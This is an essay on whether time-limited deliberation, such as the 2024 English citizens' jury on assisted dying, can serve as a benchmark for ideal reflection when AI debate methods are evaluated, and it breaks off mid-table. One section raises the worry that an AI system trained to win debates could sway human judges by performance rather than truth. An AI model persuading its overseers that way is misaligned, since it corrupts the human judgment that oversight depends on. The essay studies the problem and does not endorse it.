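# Whether actual deliberation can stand in for ideal reflection

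## What people conclude after deliberating and what they would conclude after ideal reflection

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons before a decision, alone or with others. Governments and researchers organise it because first answers to hard public questions often rest on very little information, and people often change their answers when they get time, evidence and opponents to talk to. Ideal reflection is the thinking a person would do with unlimited information, time and reasoning ability. Some philosophers explain what is good for a person by where such reflection would lead, and some researchers in AI safety (the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm) explain what an AI system should aim at in the same way. Since no one can reflect under these ideal conditions, real deliberation is the obvious substitute, but it is much less clear how good a substitute it is.

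Suppose a woman in England spends 20 minutes reading a debate between two AI systems on whether the law should permit assisted dying, in which a health professional prescribes or administers lethal drugs to a patient who asks for them. She decides that it should. A group of people who match her in age, education, politics and starting opinion spend a weekend on the same question. They read a briefing, question doctors and campaigners and argue with one another, and most of them conclude that it should not. Which verdict, if either, shows what these people would endorse on ideal reflection?

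The weekend group knows more than the woman does, which is a reason to favor its conclusion, but the final ballot doesn't show why people voted as they did. They may have learned something about safeguards that would have changed her mind too. They might instead have been moved by a retired nurse's terrible story, or by a speaker against who was better than the speaker for, or they might have been tired and gone along with their table. The woman may also have reached in 20 minutes the same conclusion she would reach after ideal reflection.

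### Quick, deliberated and ideal verdicts

The woman's answer is a quick verdict, which a person gives at once or after a short debate. The group's answer is a deliberated verdict, which a person or group gives after a real, time-limited process of learning, discussion and thought. The ideal verdict is the answer the same people would endorse after ideal reflection. There may be no single such answer, because one of them might support or oppose legalisation depending on how they worked through the arguments, and two of them with the same facts and flawless logic might still disagree about what a life is worth.

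To endorse a view reflectively is to approve of it after thinking it over. A man's parents may have taught him to believe that doctors must never kill. He endorses that belief reflectively once he has considered what it forbids, such as ending the life of a patient who has a week to live and pain that no drug controls, and still approves of it. By this definition, the weekend group's verdict is already a reflective endorsement, and so, in a way, is the woman's. Reflection comes in degrees, and it is ideal when the person has learned and considered everything relevant.

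The best-known account of how such thinking should go is reflective equilibrium, a method the political philosopher John Rawls set out in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person usually starts from her considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. She then looks for principles that fit and explain those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she changes one or the other, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree.

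Someone deliberating about assisted dying might begin by judging that a dying patient in agony may ask for a lethal drug, and explain this by the principle that competent adults may decide when to end their own lives. The principle also covers a healthy man of 25 whose girlfriend has just left him. If she can't accept that, she could narrow the principle, perhaps to terminal illness, but then she has to explain why a prognosis should matter if the principle was based on a person's right to decide. Or she could keep the principle and give up her judgment that the young man's case is different.

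The equilibrium is narrow when a person only tidies up the judgments she started with. It is wide when she has also worked through rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as free will or economics. The full wide version would take in every principle and every argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as impossibly demanding, and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it. According to an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry, a person has reached equilibrium when she is "un-inclined to revise any further", because her judgments, principles and theories together have the highest credibility for her. Someone who has heard four arguments can be in that state as easily as someone who has heard four hundred. So a member of the weekend group who goes home settled has found an equilibrium of sorts, but she may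 still be far from the ideal verdict.

### How real deliberations run

Most of the organised formats are mini-publics, groups chosen by lot to learn about a public question, discuss it and give a judgment. The political scientist James Fishkin devised one of them, the Deliberative Poll, in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers first survey a random sample on the issue, then invite the sample to one place for a weekend and send everyone briefing materials intended to be balanced. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, draw up questions, and put them to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original survey questions again. Fishkin's centre counts more than 150 of these events in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, with samples of around 200 people in some and as many as 466 in one. Participants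 don't have to agree, because the result is the difference between their individual answers before and after the event.

The organisers at Stanford University hold that the changes in opinion represent what the public would conclude if people could become more informed and more engaged. This is a fairly modest idealisation, equivalent to giving the public a weekend of good deliberation. Even if the organisers are entirely right, ideal reflection would go further, so their claim doesn't establish what people would conclude after it.

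A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and has to produce something, typically recommendations that its members vote on. Organisers commonly send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations at random, then select 50 to 200 members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and income. France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020 had 150 members. In German-speaking Belgium, a standing council of 24 citizens sets topics for separate panels of fewer than 50 people, which meet on three weekends over three months.

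Citizens' juries deliberate on a small scale, and one has considered the same question as the invented case. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British policy and research centre, commissioned a jury on assisted dying that met from April to June 2024. *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, received 147 replies, and used an algorithm to select 34 people who mirrored the population in demographics and in existing opinion on assisted dying. Thirty took part, and 28 were present for the final vote. They met for 24 hours over eight weeks, first online on weekday evenings and then in London for an evening and a full day, and each received £440.

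The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Jury* (2024) reports that the jurors worked from 20 presentations, nine information sheets, five briefings from campaign groups, five films about people with experience of the issue, and a panel discussion. Advocates appeared in pairs, one for changing the law and one against. Two academic lawyers sat with the jury as neutral "Jury Friends" to answer questions and help members test the evidence. The jurors voted by secret ballot.

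At the start, 17 of the 28 final voters thought assisted dying should be legal, five disagreed, and six took neither side. At the end, when the question was worded slightly differently, 20 wanted the law changed, seven did not, and one was undecided. The number strongly in favour rose from ten to 16. Some jurors said they had changed their minds several times, so there may have been many shifts in both directions despite the small net change. Hopkins and colleagues did not track these shifts and thought doing so would have been impossible.

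The same project also collected something close to quick verdicts. In an online survey of about 2,000 people in England, designed to take 10 to 15 minutes, 69% thought assisted dying should be legal, compared with 71% of the jury in its final vote. The survey and jury results differed more on the terms. In a second survey, 70% of respondents would have restricted assisted dying to people with six months to live, whereas the jurors cast eight votes for including that limit and eight for having no time limit. So, unlike in the invented case, the jury's conclusion after deliberation was close to the quick verdict on the main question. A single jury of 28, with no comparison group, can't show much about what deliberation does. Nor would agreement prove that either answer is the ideal verdict, since people can still be making the same mistake after they deliberate.

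### AI debate and the missing answer key

The debate that the woman reads comes from a real proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a human judge reads the transcript and picks the winner, and training rewards winning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates this with a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the Bali side replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and if the Alaska side has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge doesn't have to research passports or hear every possible argument. If the losing side is skilled and chose this argument as its strongest, its defeat is evidence that the arguments it left out would have failed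 too. Irving and Askell hope that the best strategy in such a game is to give true and useful answers. They expect debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it, so that a strong judge reaches answers she could not have found alone, and a prejudiced one hears arguments made to fit her prejudice.

Researchers can test this where they know the answer and the judge does not. In one informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson picked the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question. Irving and Askell could tell this was a mistake because the experts knew the answer. On assisted dying, the experts can correct the woman about how often doctors misjudge a prognosis, but nobody has a list of right answers on whether the law should let patients choose death. Irving and Askell note that if researchers had a source of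 truth, they would train the AI system on it directly, but without one they cannot measure whether debate gave the correct answer. Longer deliberation is appealing because, if it gets people closer to what they would finally endorse, researchers could use deliberated verdicts as a benchmark for scoring quick ones.

The link between ideal reflection and AI debate goes back to the same 2019 paper. Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, wanted a definition of alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. They did not think it enough to ask people directly, because people are biased, lack specialist knowledge and can't think through very large problems, and because some answers are right only within a particular community. So they imagine taking the limits away. Someone points out a person's biases in a way that helps her avoid them, she has access to all the knowledge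 in the world, and she can think for as long as she likes. Alignment could then mean "the answer they give then". This is the ideal verdict under another name. (They call it reflective equilibrium, which stretches the term, since principles and judgments can fit together in the head of someone who knows rather little.)

Irving and Askell themselves write that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for human beings. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a person is a perfectly rational agent inside "an error-prone psychological shell". The definition seems to need something like that picture, in which errors can be removed to find what the person wanted all along. If her biases, feelings and values developed together, correcting her errors means choosing which of these to keep. For example, when a juror recoils at the thought of a doctor giving a lethal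 injection, it is unclear whether the reaction is a bias to correct or one of the values that the exercise is supposed to find. Irving and Askell also expected people and cultures to go on disagreeing even at the end of reflection. They thought an AI system should then recognise the disagreement and either pick an action that is reasonable under each view or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

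They suggest a modest use for slower thinking, which is to help find good judges for debates. A judge's verdicts could be compared with those of other judges, known experts, or people who have had more time to think. "More time" may not mean much here, since the instructions for their sample debate ask judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes. They would like this filter to work without an independent source of truth, but say researchers will need one at the experimental stage to find out whether the filter works. That is feasible for computer science. For assisted dying, there is no answer key, so the same problem returns when researchers test the filter. Using slower thinkers to help pick out careful judges also requires much less of them than treating their answer as the right one.

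### The question and three worries about it

When people answer a question of value after a real, time-limited deliberation, how much does their answer reveal about the answer they would endorse after ideal reflection? And does it reveal enough more than their quick verdict to serve as the benchmark for that verdict?

One worry is that using actual deliberation to stand in for ideal reflection is circular, because the design of the deliberation depends on a view of what good thinking looks like. Someone had to decide that 24 hours was enough for the English jury on assisted dying, that advocates should come in pairs, and that religious speakers belonged on the programme. The natural way to check those decisions is to deliberate about them, but someone would have to choose the rules for that deliberation too.

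Another problem is path dependence, where the conclusion people reach depends on the order in which they encounter arguments, facts or experiences. The English jurors heard campaigning organisations and religious speakers on 15 May, and a week later they heard about disability, palliative care and people's own experience. Nobody knows whether the votes would have been the same if the two evenings had been swapped. If order can change the outcome, a verdict reached by deliberation may partly reflect the timetable, and even unlimited reflection might not lead to a single conclusion for that verdict to approximate.

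The worry about persuasion bears most directly on AI debate. The weekend group may have changed its mind because the better performer spoke against legalisation, and an AI system trained to win over judges could be a far better performer than any campaigner. The members may well say on Sunday evening that they are glad they changed their minds, but they would be saying so after the weekend had already changed them.

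## What ideal reflection would be and whether it gives one answer

A deliberated verdict can stand in for an ideal verdict only if there is an ideal verdict, and philosophers disagree about whether there is. Those who believe in one often start with cases where someone stops wanting something after learning a fact. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes wanting to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defense attorney. The change is clearly for the better, and the information seems to be the reason. If one fact can improve what a person wants, perhaps all the facts would show what she should want.

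The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives another argument for idealizing. It criticizes the view that an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. On that view, everyone is infallible about right and wrong, so there is no point in thinking about them. The woman who came to support assisted dying after 20 minutes would be right because she supported it, and if she changed her mind the next morning, she would be right again. Nobody would need a benchmark for her quick verdict, since it couldn't be mistaken.

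### Four versions of the ideal

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act wrong is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. Richard Brandt (1979), Peter Railton (1986) and Michael Smith (1994) appealed instead to an improved version of the particular person, and their conditions for that improved version overlap.

| Philosopher | Whose attitudes count | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
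| Firth | Any ideal observer's | Knows all the nonmoral facts, imagines them vividly, has no stake in the case, stays calm, is consistent |
| Brandt | The person's own, after exposure to the facts | Has brought the available information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time |
| Railton | Her ideal self's, on behalf of her actual self | Has full and vivid information about herself and her situation, and makes no errors of reasoning |
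| Smith | Her ideal self's, on behalf of her actual self | Has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has worked her desires into a coherent whole |

The encyclopedia article *Ideal observer theory* explains that Firth gave his observer only nonmoral facts because the account would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were wrong. Railton's ideal self gives advice instead of setting an example. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author explain why philosophers moved from what the ideal self wants to what she would advise, using the case of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self has no wish to look it up because she already knows. Theories based on this advice are now called ideal advisor accounts.

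Brandt and Railton were mainly explaining what is good for one person, whereas a vote on assisted dying is about what the law should allow everyone to do. But the same conditions apply to the vote, as do most of the difficulties.

Suppose a juror called Ruth opposes legalisation and wrongly believes that hospices can relieve all pain. Full information would correct that belief. She might then accept that some patients die in agony but still give the fact no weight, because to her it is only a figure on an information sheet. Vivid imagination is supposed to deal with this. Ruth also believes that a patient may have her ventilator switched off, that a doctor may never give a lethal drug, and that there is no moral difference between the two. Coherence requires her to give up one of these three beliefs, but it doesn't tell her which. She is also voting two weeks after her husband died in the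 care of a doctor she despises. The condition of calm replaces her current vote with the one she would cast if she could think about doctors in general without thinking about that doctor.

These corrections differ in kind. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith discusses eight cases of people whom idealization would improve, and says that basically only one is a plain mistake about how to get what the person already wants. In that case, a man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings. In the other cases, idealization has to favor some of the person's attitudes over others. Francene, for example, prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, so at least one of these preferences has to change. Much of the appeal of ideal reflection comes from cases like Loeb's attorney, but correcting Ruth's belief about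 hospices is much easier to defend than deciding which of her three convictions she should give up.

### Whether the ideal self speaks for the actual one

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view from which a person could survey all the lives she might lead, each as it would feel to the person leading it. Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two objections in a review.

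One problem is that the person may not care what her advisor wants, and a person's good has to connect with something she cares about. To understand her options fully, the advisor may need feelings that she doesn't have. For example, if a woman freely points out her friends' faults, her advisor can't grasp how much this hurts them unless he can feel it as they do, and once he feels it he may want her to stop. If she has no such empathy, she may not care that he wants this. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self urging her to order the chocolate pie.

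The other objection is that there could be no such advisor.

1. To choose between two very different lives, the advisor must fully appreciate both.
2. Fully appreciating a life requires being a certain sort of person to begin with. Someone attentive to other people's feelings can't also know from the inside what it is like to be happily oblivious to them.
3. An advisor who managed both would have to change so completely from one to the other that he had no settled character of his own.
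4. Without a settled character, he couldn't prefer one life to the other, so he would have no advice to give.

David Sobel, who defends ideal advisor accounts, admits to a similar difficulty. His example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) is first kisses, because someone who has had many can't find out what another would have been like as the first. He had earlier considered an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. As crazy88 and the co-author recount, Sobel thought that remembering a life in this way might be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive the advisor mad. A similar problem could arise with assisted dying. A nurse who has attended 500 deaths knows a great deal that Ruth doesn't, but she may no longer be able to see a death as a daughter sees her mother's. An ideal judge of the law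 may need both ways of seeing a death.

Gerald Beaulieu (1997) replies to the first objection in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder advisor. The reply seems weaker for someone who is perfectly happy being blunt.

Norlin answers the second objection by saying that Rosati shows only that the advisor is hard to imagine, not that he is impossible. He adds that her argument applies only if full information means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, the ideal self stays recognisable. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person has the available information and isn't in emotional distress. The organisers of a citizens' jury try to provide quite similar conditions.

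An ideal self who knows only what Ruth could take in can still be mistaken, and a better-informed self could correct her. But removing this limit on her knowledge may remove what makes her opinion matter to Ruth. Murphy (1999) cites Sobel's worry that people value things as they do largely because of the limits that full information would remove.

### Enoch's watch

In the 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch asked what entitles some philosophers to appeal to an ideal at all. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to look at your watch, and to improve the watch by changing the battery or cleaning it. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, because the watch showed it, there would be nothing to gain from a new battery.

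Enoch's targets are subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. They deny that there is an independent truth about her good for her desires to track, so they can't justify idealizing her desires as a way to make them more accurate, as one might justify repairing a watch. Enoch rejects the reply that idealized desires give more believable results, such as not counting it good for a man to drink petrol that he takes for gin. He thinks a theory needs a reason for its conditions other than that they produce the answers people wanted. So he thinks subjectivists must choose between counting actual desires, which fits their view but gives hopeless answers, and counting idealized desires without a good reason. He makes an exception for those who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

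Sobel replies that the facts the ideal self needs to get right are facts about the options. Someone testing which ice cream she likes best will clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that leftover tastes such as toothpaste don't distort her reactions. She wants to react to the ice cream as it really is, even though there is no independent truth about her favourite flavour for her to discover. In the same way, a desire based on a false picture is in a sense a desire for something else. If Ruth rejects a law because she thinks it lets doctors act without a patient's consent, when in fact it forbids this, she hasn't yet rejected that law.

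Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, whose title suggests that he was not persuaded. Sobel's answer seems convincing where it applies, but it doesn't cover every condition. It justifies requiring information and vivid imagination, but it justifies requiring calm only where strong feeling distorts a person's picture of the options. If Ruth sees exactly how the law would work and hates it because she is grieving, her desire already responds to the law as it is, and subjectivists need some other reason to prefer what she would want a year later. Carlsmith raises the same problem when he asks why we should favor a cool hour over a hot one. Requiring coherence is similarly hard to justify, since Ruth could understand the law perfectly and still hold her three incompatible convictions.

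### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith thinks that a mind able to hold full information would be more like a god than like the same person after a lot of reading. He imagines that "galaxy Joe," a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, shows him its ideal world. In it, light bounces in complicated patterns among tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

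By assumption, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him, but he can't tell whether that should impress him now. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith is too limited to see, or may have become an alien who happens to have a human past. Telling insight from mind-hacking is hard enough with ordinary books and speakers. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog. Most people would presumably say no, and they would then need to explain why the human case is different.

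On the view Carlsmith is examining, a person's values simply are whatever comes out of the idealization. So it doesn't help to say that the ideal self should get more intelligence and keep the same values, because there is nothing to check the result against. Engineers could make that check on a robot that had "maximize paperclips" written in one place in its program. They could increase its knowledge as much as they liked and confirm that the line was still there. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such place, and that their beliefs, desires and habits are tangled together.

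Galaxy Joe would be an especially awkward advisor on assisted dying. Another of Sobel's objections, as crazy88 and the co-author summarize it, is that an ideal self used to a far richer existence might see an ordinary human life as we see life after a severe brain injury. The ideal self might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. She would learn very little from that judgment about whether her own life was worth living, because it would be about how far she falls short of her ideal self.

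Even a trustworthy galaxy Joe might have no single answer. Carlsmith relies on David Hume's idea that facts alone, even all of them together, can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. Even if Ruth learned exactly how many patients a law would spare a terrible death, and how many frail people would ask to die because they felt like a burden, she would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

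Reflective equilibrium doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody has to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Scientists can favour simple theories because they have often turned out to be true, but a subjectivist has no independent truth about value to test that preference against. Ruth might also set the weights differently depending on what she read first. If she wants an ideal process to choose the weights, she will have to choose that process too.

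### Convergence, vagueness and majorities

None of this proves that ideal selves would disagree. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires. Carlsmith allows that many ways of idealizing a person might give roughly the same result, in which case it would hardly matter which one she used. He calls this a hope, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm it. Researchers can find out whether real people come to agree more as they learn and think, but those people might converge for a month and then split over an argument that none of them had heard before.

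A subjectivist could instead accept some vagueness. Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, Ruth's ideal verdict could be clear about some laws but not others.

Agreement among most of the ideal selves may also be enough. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximizing the amount of helium in the universe, so he would be making a mistake if he did either. Nearly all of Ruth's ideal selves would presumably reject a law that let relatives order the drugs without asking the patient. So some verdicts can be wrong even if no single verdict is right. Unfortunately, the ideal selves agree most on questions that nobody needs help answering. Governments put questions to citizens' juries when thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about them, and one person's ideal selves may well disagree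 about those questions too.

Taking a vote among a person's possible selves is also difficult. crazy88 and the co-author discuss a parliament in which versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. They point out that if most paths drove the person insane, choosing members at random could produce a parliament with an insane majority. Someone would therefore have to decide which versions were fit to be members.

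They still think such a parliament could be useful for a less demanding job. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The designers of such a system need a good enough estimate of what people value, and can leave philosophers to define value in every possible case. A benchmark is also an estimate, so the examples of the first kiss and the galaxy-sized brain may count less against it than against a definition, but there still has to be something for it to estimate.

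Carlsmith puts more trust in an ideal self that is closer to his actual self. He imagines a ghost version of himself that has endless patience and can go anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. When he lets the ghost copy itself, alter its own mind and build civilizations, he trusts it less as it becomes harder to understand. If Ruth is like him, she has most reason to defer to an ideal self who has developed somewhat beyond her but can still explain how it got there.

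### Which self to idealize

The answer may also depend on when in a person's life the reflection starts, since people's outlooks change. Sobel pointed out that a person may therefore have a different ideal self for each stage of her life, and that these selves may give conflicting advice.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, finds a practical version of this in AI advisors that would help people live better by their own standards. He imagines an advisor that builds one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and gives advice that should narrow the gap. In his example, the user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered her. The models show a lapsed vegetarian who wants to return to vegetarianism, so the advisor answers accordingly, but she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in the answer. The models may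 have been wrong from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold them and be making excuses because the food smells good.

Lang calls the difficulty of choosing a reference point the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values she began with, ignoring real changes of mind. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says she values now, indulging every moment of weakness. Lang thinks neither works as a general policy. He recommends that the advisor and the user reason together and explain themselves to each other, and that the advisor ask for a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. This seems sensible, though he concedes that in the trickiest cases a real change of values can sound almost exactly like an excuse. The advisor also can't simply use the person she hopes to become as the standard because,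 as Lang notes, people's pictures of that person may be incomplete, romanticized or contradictory.

A jury faces the same choice. Suppose a man arrives in April convinced that doctors must never kill, and votes in June to let them. His ideal verdict could be the one he would reach by reflecting ideally from his April views or from his June views. If those verdicts differ, the jury may have moved him closer to one and further from the other, and his vote can't show which one should count.

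### One ideal verdict, several or none

If Ruth has one ideal verdict, a real deliberation succeeds for her when her vote matches it. A longer process is better if it brings more people to their own ideal verdicts, which may differ from person to person. The ideal verdicts of the 28 people who voted at the end of the English jury could have included some for changing the law and some against, so the ideal result might have been a split vote.

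If she has several, the target is a range. A deliberation can still go wrong by ending outside that range, for instance with a law that ignores the patient's consent. But no answer within the range is closer to the ideal than another, so researchers who used a deliberated verdict as a benchmark would be wrong to mark down a quick verdict merely for differing from it. The English jurors split evenly over the six-month limit. Perhaps both answers were within the range for most of them, or perhaps one group was mistaken. We can't tell which from the tie alone, because it shows only what different people thought, not how many answers each of them could have come to endorse.

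Ruth might also have no ideal verdict. Rosati may be right that nobody could occupy the fully informed standpoint, Ruth might go on changing her mind forever, or her ideal selves might disagree so widely that their answers ruled out no verdict. A jury could still teach her how hospices work, and there might be good political reasons to hold one. But there would be no ideal verdict for the jury's verdict to approximate, so it would make no sense to call it more accurate than her quick one.

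A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, would treat the verdict of ideal reflection as evidence of what is true. Enoch's watch is no puzzle for her, because she sees ideal reflection as a more reliable guide to moral truth, just as a better watch is a more reliable guide to the time but doesn't determine it. If ideal selves disagree, at least some of them are probably wrong. If they all agree, this is a good sign that they are right but no guarantee, unless she also believes that ideal reflection always finds the truth. If there is no ideal verdict, the question of assisted dying may still have a right answer, which the jury could reach in some other way.

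For an anti-realist of the kind Carlsmith discusses, the ideal verdict is what makes an answer right for Ruth. If there were several ideal verdicts, no hidden fact would settle which was correct. If there were no ideal verdict, she would have to make up her own mind without a standard to match. Carlsmith once thought that people could put off choosing between realism and anti-realism, since realists and anti-realists would both tell them to reflect as well as they could. He is now less sure, partly because he doubts that "reflect as well as you can" picks out one definite procedure. He also denies that agreement among all of a person's ideal selves would bind her. When a friend was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

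## What it means for a real verdict to stand in for an ideal one

The claim that a weekend of deliberation can stand in for ideal reflection could mean any of four things. The weekend's verdict might be evidence of the ideal verdict. It might match the ideal verdict more often than a quick verdict does. It might let researchers correctly rank formats of AI debate by how often each leads judges to the ideal verdict. Or it might replace the ideal verdict, so that what people actually conclude together is what counts. These claims are easy to confuse, but good support for one may not support another.

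### Evidence, accuracy and ranking

The evidence claim is the weakest. Suppose Ruth thinks she is equally likely to support or oppose legalising assisted dying after ideal reflection. She then hears that a group of people much like her spent a weekend on the question and voted for legalisation. If groups like this reach the ideal verdict 80% of the time, whether that verdict is for or against, she should now be 80% confident that she would support legalisation. If they reach it 55% of the time, she should be 55% confident, and she has learned little. The claim is false if such groups are equally likely to vote for a law whether the ideal verdict is for or against it. This would happen if the side with the warmer speaker always won and the speakers' warmth had nothing to do with the ideal verdict.

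The accuracy claim is that people's deliberated verdicts match ideal verdicts more often than their quick verdicts on the same questions do. One case where the quick verdict was right and the deliberated one was wrong wouldn't refute it. The claim would be false if quick verdicts were right at least as often, which could happen if people began with sound instincts and clever campaigners talked them out of those instincts. Even then, a deliberated verdict could be evidence, because a verdict that is right 60% of the time is better than a guess, even if quick verdicts are right 70% of the time.

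Researchers choosing between two debate formats can't count how often each format leads judges to the ideal verdict, so they count how often its verdicts agree with a deliberated benchmark. The ranking claim is that the format that agrees with the benchmark more often also reaches the ideal verdict more often.

Only indirect evidence could count against any of these claims, because nobody can observe an ideal verdict. If pairs of matched groups deliberated separately and agreed no more often than two coin tosses would, it would be hard to believe that Ruth could learn anything from their verdicts. Researchers can also run the same kind of deliberation on questions with known answers and see how often people get them right.

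### Replacing the ideal: Habermas and Rawls

The claim that a real verdict replaces the ideal one is about what the real verdict does, not how often the two match. Ruth's neighbour can't take her car without asking, even if she would have said yes, because only her actual consent gives him permission. Actual agreement on a law may also do something that no prediction about ideal reflection could do.

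Of all philosophers, Jürgen Habermas came closest to this view. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), he held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could agree to it as participants in a discussion of reasons. Immanuel Kant had thought that a person could test a norm alone, by asking whether she could will it for everybody. Habermas replied that she can't rely on imagining herself in everyone else's place, since other people understand their lives and interests in ways she may not expect. Ruth can't find out what a man with motor neurone disease would accept by picturing herself in his wheelchair, because she may picture it wrongly, and he has to be able to tell her so.

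Habermas also gave agreement a different role in morality than in science. If everyone who examines the evidence accepts that a drug stops pain, their agreement only points to a fact that already existed. But he thought that when people accept a norm for good reasons, their agreement makes "a constructive contribution" to its validity. The agreement has to come from reasons that each of them finds convincing. A juror who votes yes so that everyone can go home, or in exchange for a vote on something else, hasn't agreed in this sense.

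John Rawls based his theory of justice on a hypothetical agreement instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as a perspective that anyone can adopt when thinking about the most basic principles of justice. A person at her desk can ask what representatives of all the adult members of a society would agree to if they lacked the information about themselves that would make the agreement unfair. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) similarly held that ordinary citizens should think of themselves "as if they were legislators" and ask which laws it would be most reasonable to enact, for reasons they could reasonably offer one another. On this approach, a real jury might help Ruth notice a consideration she had missed, but its vote isn't part of what makes a law just.

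According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas objected to designing a society's basic norms "on the drafting table" and then checking the society against them, because he thought this gave philosophers a job that belonged to citizens. He would presumably have objected even more strongly to an AI company working out the ideal verdict on assisted dying and delivering it to the public.

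Yet Habermas doesn't support replacing the ideal verdict with whatever a jury decides. His test requires everyone concerned to agree, whereas the English jury had only 28 voters, and even they disagreed. He also wrote that valid norms are those people *could* agree to, and that those who reach agreement are fallible. On his view, real discussion is necessary, but a particular discussion can still reach the wrong conclusion.

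Critics doubt that Habermas can distinguish actual from hypothetical agreement. Since nobody could assemble everyone a law affects, he lets participants speak for absent people by imagining their points of view. On assisted dying, the absent would include people too ill to attend and people not yet born. But if 28 jurors may imagine what all of these people would say, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, their discussion differs little from one that a single person conducts in her head. Christopher McMahon raised a different problem, which arises if a norm is valid only through the joint judgment of all. Suppose everyone has agreed that a doctor must obtain a patient's consent twice, and one doctor then ignores the rule. He evidently no longer agrees, so the norm is no longer valid, and nobody can criticise him for breaking it.

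The replacement claim would be false if people could follow the right process faithfully and still reach a mistaken verdict. If the jurors learn a year later that an expert had misread a table, and say that they got it wrong, they are judging their vote by a standard other than the vote itself. A defender could answer that a second, better-informed discussion overrules the first. But a third could overrule the second, and a defender who allows for every future correction is again appealing to something very like ideal reflection.

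A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. A group's decision can have authority whether or not it is correct, just as an acquittal frees even a defendant who committed the crime. A parliament might have good reasons to give a citizens' assembly's decisions this kind of authority. But researchers scoring debates need to know which verdicts are correct.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect benchmark

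Suppose for now that every question in a large set of yes/no questions has exactly one ideal verdict. The quick verdict matches the ideal one with probability *a*, and the benchmark matches it with probability *b*. The two verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer.

If their errors are unrelated, both are right with probability *ab* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Shared error is the tendency of the two to be wrong on the same questions, and its measure is the covariance *c* of their errors. The covariance is the amount by which the probability that both are wrong exceeds what it would be for unrelated errors. The probability that both are right rises by the same amount, since *a* and *b* haven't changed and mistakes that fall on the same questions leave more questions on which neither is mistaken. So:

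**Probability of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 2*c***

Suppose the benchmark is right 80% of the time. Judges using Format A are right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the benchmark's, so *c* is 0. Judges using Format B are right 65% of the time, but they tend to be wrong in the same cases as the benchmark, and *c* is 0.10.

| Out of 100 questions | Format A | Format B |
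|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict and benchmark both right | 60 | 62 |
| Quick verdict and benchmark both wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Quick verdict right, benchmark wrong | 15 | 3 |
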